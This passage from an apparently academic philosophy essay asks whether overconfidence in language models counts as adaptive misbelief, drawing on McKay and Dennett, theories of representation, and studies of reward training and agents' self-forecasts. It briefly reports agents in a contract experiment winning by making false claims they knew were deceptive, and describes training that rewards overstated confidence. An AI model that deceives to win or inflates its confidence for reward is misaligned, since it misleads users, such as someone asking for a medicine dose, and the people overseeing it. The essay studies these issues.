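| $1 | 50% | $0.60 | $0.00 |
| $3 | 75% | $0.20 | −$1.00 |
| $9 | 90% | −$1.00 | −$4.00 |

If the model acts on an 80% estimate and doesn't mind risk, it will accept at a penalty of $3 and decline at $9. If it acts on an accurate internal estimate and only overstates its chances, it will decline even at $3. A model with a fixed habit of trying will accept at every penalty, whatever it believes. The models that Kalai and colleagues tested still answered far too often under penalties of 3 and 9. They therefore can't have both had accurate confidence and applied the stated rule sensibly, but they may have been extremely overconfident or answered out of habit.

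Running the same test before and after reward training would show what the training had changed. If stated confidence rose while choices and internal signals stayed the same, training would have produced an overstated report. If all three shifted towards greater confidence, the result could reasonably be called a false belief. The test could also help show whether a drop in stated confidence after RLCR came from better judgement or from the model learning to report a judgement it already made.

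The evidence so far differs by task. On short factual questions, models seem to have usable information about their accuracy that they don't always report or act on. When they forecast whether they will succeed at long tasks, they often seem to have little such information, and they make worse choices as a result.

### Does the false belief bring the benefit?

Even if an overconfident model really misjudges its chances, the misjudgement is adaptive only if holding it increases the model's reward. Suppose two models each have a 20% chance of guessing an answer correctly, but one estimates its chance at 20% and the other at 70%. Under right-or-wrong scoring, both should guess and both score 0.2 on average, so the false belief neither raises nor lowers reward. If a wrong answer loses one point, the accurate model abstains and scores 0, while the other guesses and loses 0.6 on average.

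Raters reward confident wording, which a model can produce without a confident belief. Trivers's theory suggests that a false belief could still help, since a sincere believer might write more persuasively than a liar. But in Ying and colleagues' contract experiment, agents won more often by making false claims, which they readily identified as deceptive afterwards. Written text also lacks cues, such as a trembling voice, that can reveal a lie. A false belief might still make persuasive writing easier for a network to learn, but nobody has shown that it does.

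Overconfidence is more likely to help by making an agent persist. Three-quarters of the way through its tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 put its chance of success at 17% on average, but it went on to succeed 27% of the time. An agent that gave up whenever its estimate fell below 20% would abandon some tasks it could have finished, and an inflated estimate would keep it working. An athlete who has to believe she will win gold in order to win silver benefits in the same way. As with the athlete, though, there is a simpler fix, because a developer could tell the agent to give up less easily.

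### Who the overconfidence benefits

McKay and Dennett count a device as a model of adaptive misbelief only if it misinforms its user by design and the user benefits. They repeat an imaginary example from Stich about a culture that considers the number 88888888 terribly unlucky. A company makes a calculator that shows a random number whenever the answer would be 88888888, advertises the feature, and sells more calculators.

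An overconfident chatbot may also sell well, but it differs from the lucky calculator in two ways. The calculator's buyers know about the false answers and want them, whereas someone who asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to take wants the right dose and could be hurt by a confident wrong answer. The chatbot's overconfidence is also probably not deliberate, unlike the calculator's false answers. If developers reward the answers people prefer and get exaggeration as a side effect, the chatbot is more like the car mirror, which distorts distances because it gives a wide view. Unlike the chatbot's overconfidence, though, the mirror's distortion comes with a warning and a benefit to the driver.

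Whether the overconfidence is a malfunction depends on whose standard we use. McKay and Dennett describe a computer program that solves physics problems with Newton's laws and gets a wrong answer for an apple moving at nearly the speed of light. The error is a malfunction if the programmer meant the program to solve every kind of physics problem, but a tolerated error if the programmer chose Newton's laws because they were easier to use and told customers about the limit.

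*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that designers' intentions give a language model the proper function of producing true sentences relevant to the questions people ask. By that standard, a confident falsehood is a malfunction, or at best a tolerated limitation if the developer has warned customers to expect some falsehoods. The same answer is a success by the standard of the training signal, because answers like it earned reward.

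Garson's theory allows both to be right. Two processes can give the same trait conflicting functions. For example, the brain's reward system evolved to make people pursue things like food and sex, but in an addict, learning can give it the function of making them pursue cocaine instead. Similarly, a model's answers could have the intended function of informing people and an acquired function of scoring well.

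The one clear false belief here is that of the user who trusts the wrong answer. McKay and Dennett exclude such cases because they are looking for beliefs that benefit the believer.

### Whether models have beliefs at all

McKay and Dennett define a belief as a state of an organism. Language models aren't organisms, and philosophers disagree about whether they have anything comparable.

Some people deny that the outputs of language models mean anything, as in the paper *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* illustrates this kind of view with the Old Man of the Mountain, a rock formation that looked like a face. The American politician Daniel Webster read it as a sculpture by God with a message for humanity, but the message was only his interpretation. If chatbots' answers are like this, a model can neither believe something false nor lie about its confidence.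 People could still check how often statements labelled "90% sure" are right, so calibration would still be a useful measure of the model as a tool.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* takes the middle position that ChatGPT's outputs can be true or false because of what its designers intended, just as a watch can show the wrong time. On this view, an overconfident answer is a false reading, which doesn't imply anything about beliefs inside the model.

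Others look for representation in the network itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, one family of theories explains what a mental state is about by its function, which comes from natural selection or a similar process. On this view, a toad's brain state represents flies because such states helped earlier toads catch them. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* argues that large language models can meet the requirements for representation, with training taking the place of evolution. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that training for factual accuracy can give internal states the function of carrying information about the world. If so, a state that represents an answer as probably right can be mistaken, and a model could in principle hold a misbelief.

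*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* raises the odder possibility that an overconfident model has no false belief about the world. If human-feedback training directs a model's representations towards what people believe, an internal signal of high confidence might represent that people will accept the answer, rather than that the answer is true. The signal would then be correct whenever people accept the answer, even if the answer is wrong.

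It may also be possible to explain what a model represents without appealing to its history. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues for an alternative to functions that depend on a system's past. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) recommends the philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory, which relaxes many of the evolutionary requirements and stresses that what a state represents depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it. On an approach like this, Barkan and colleagues' contracts matter more than how training produced the estimates. If a model uses an estimate to decide whether to take a job, the estimate does much of what a belief does.

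McKay and Dennett add a condition that applies whichever theory is right. As in their discussion of hope and stress hormones, a false state counts as a misbelief only if it misinforms the whole organism fairly steadily. By that standard, the estimates in Kaddour and colleagues' study are poor candidates for beliefs. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates of the chance of success averaged 17% when it saw the work in progress and 61% when it saw only the finished code. If a person's opinion changed that much depending on how the work was presented, it would not seem settled.
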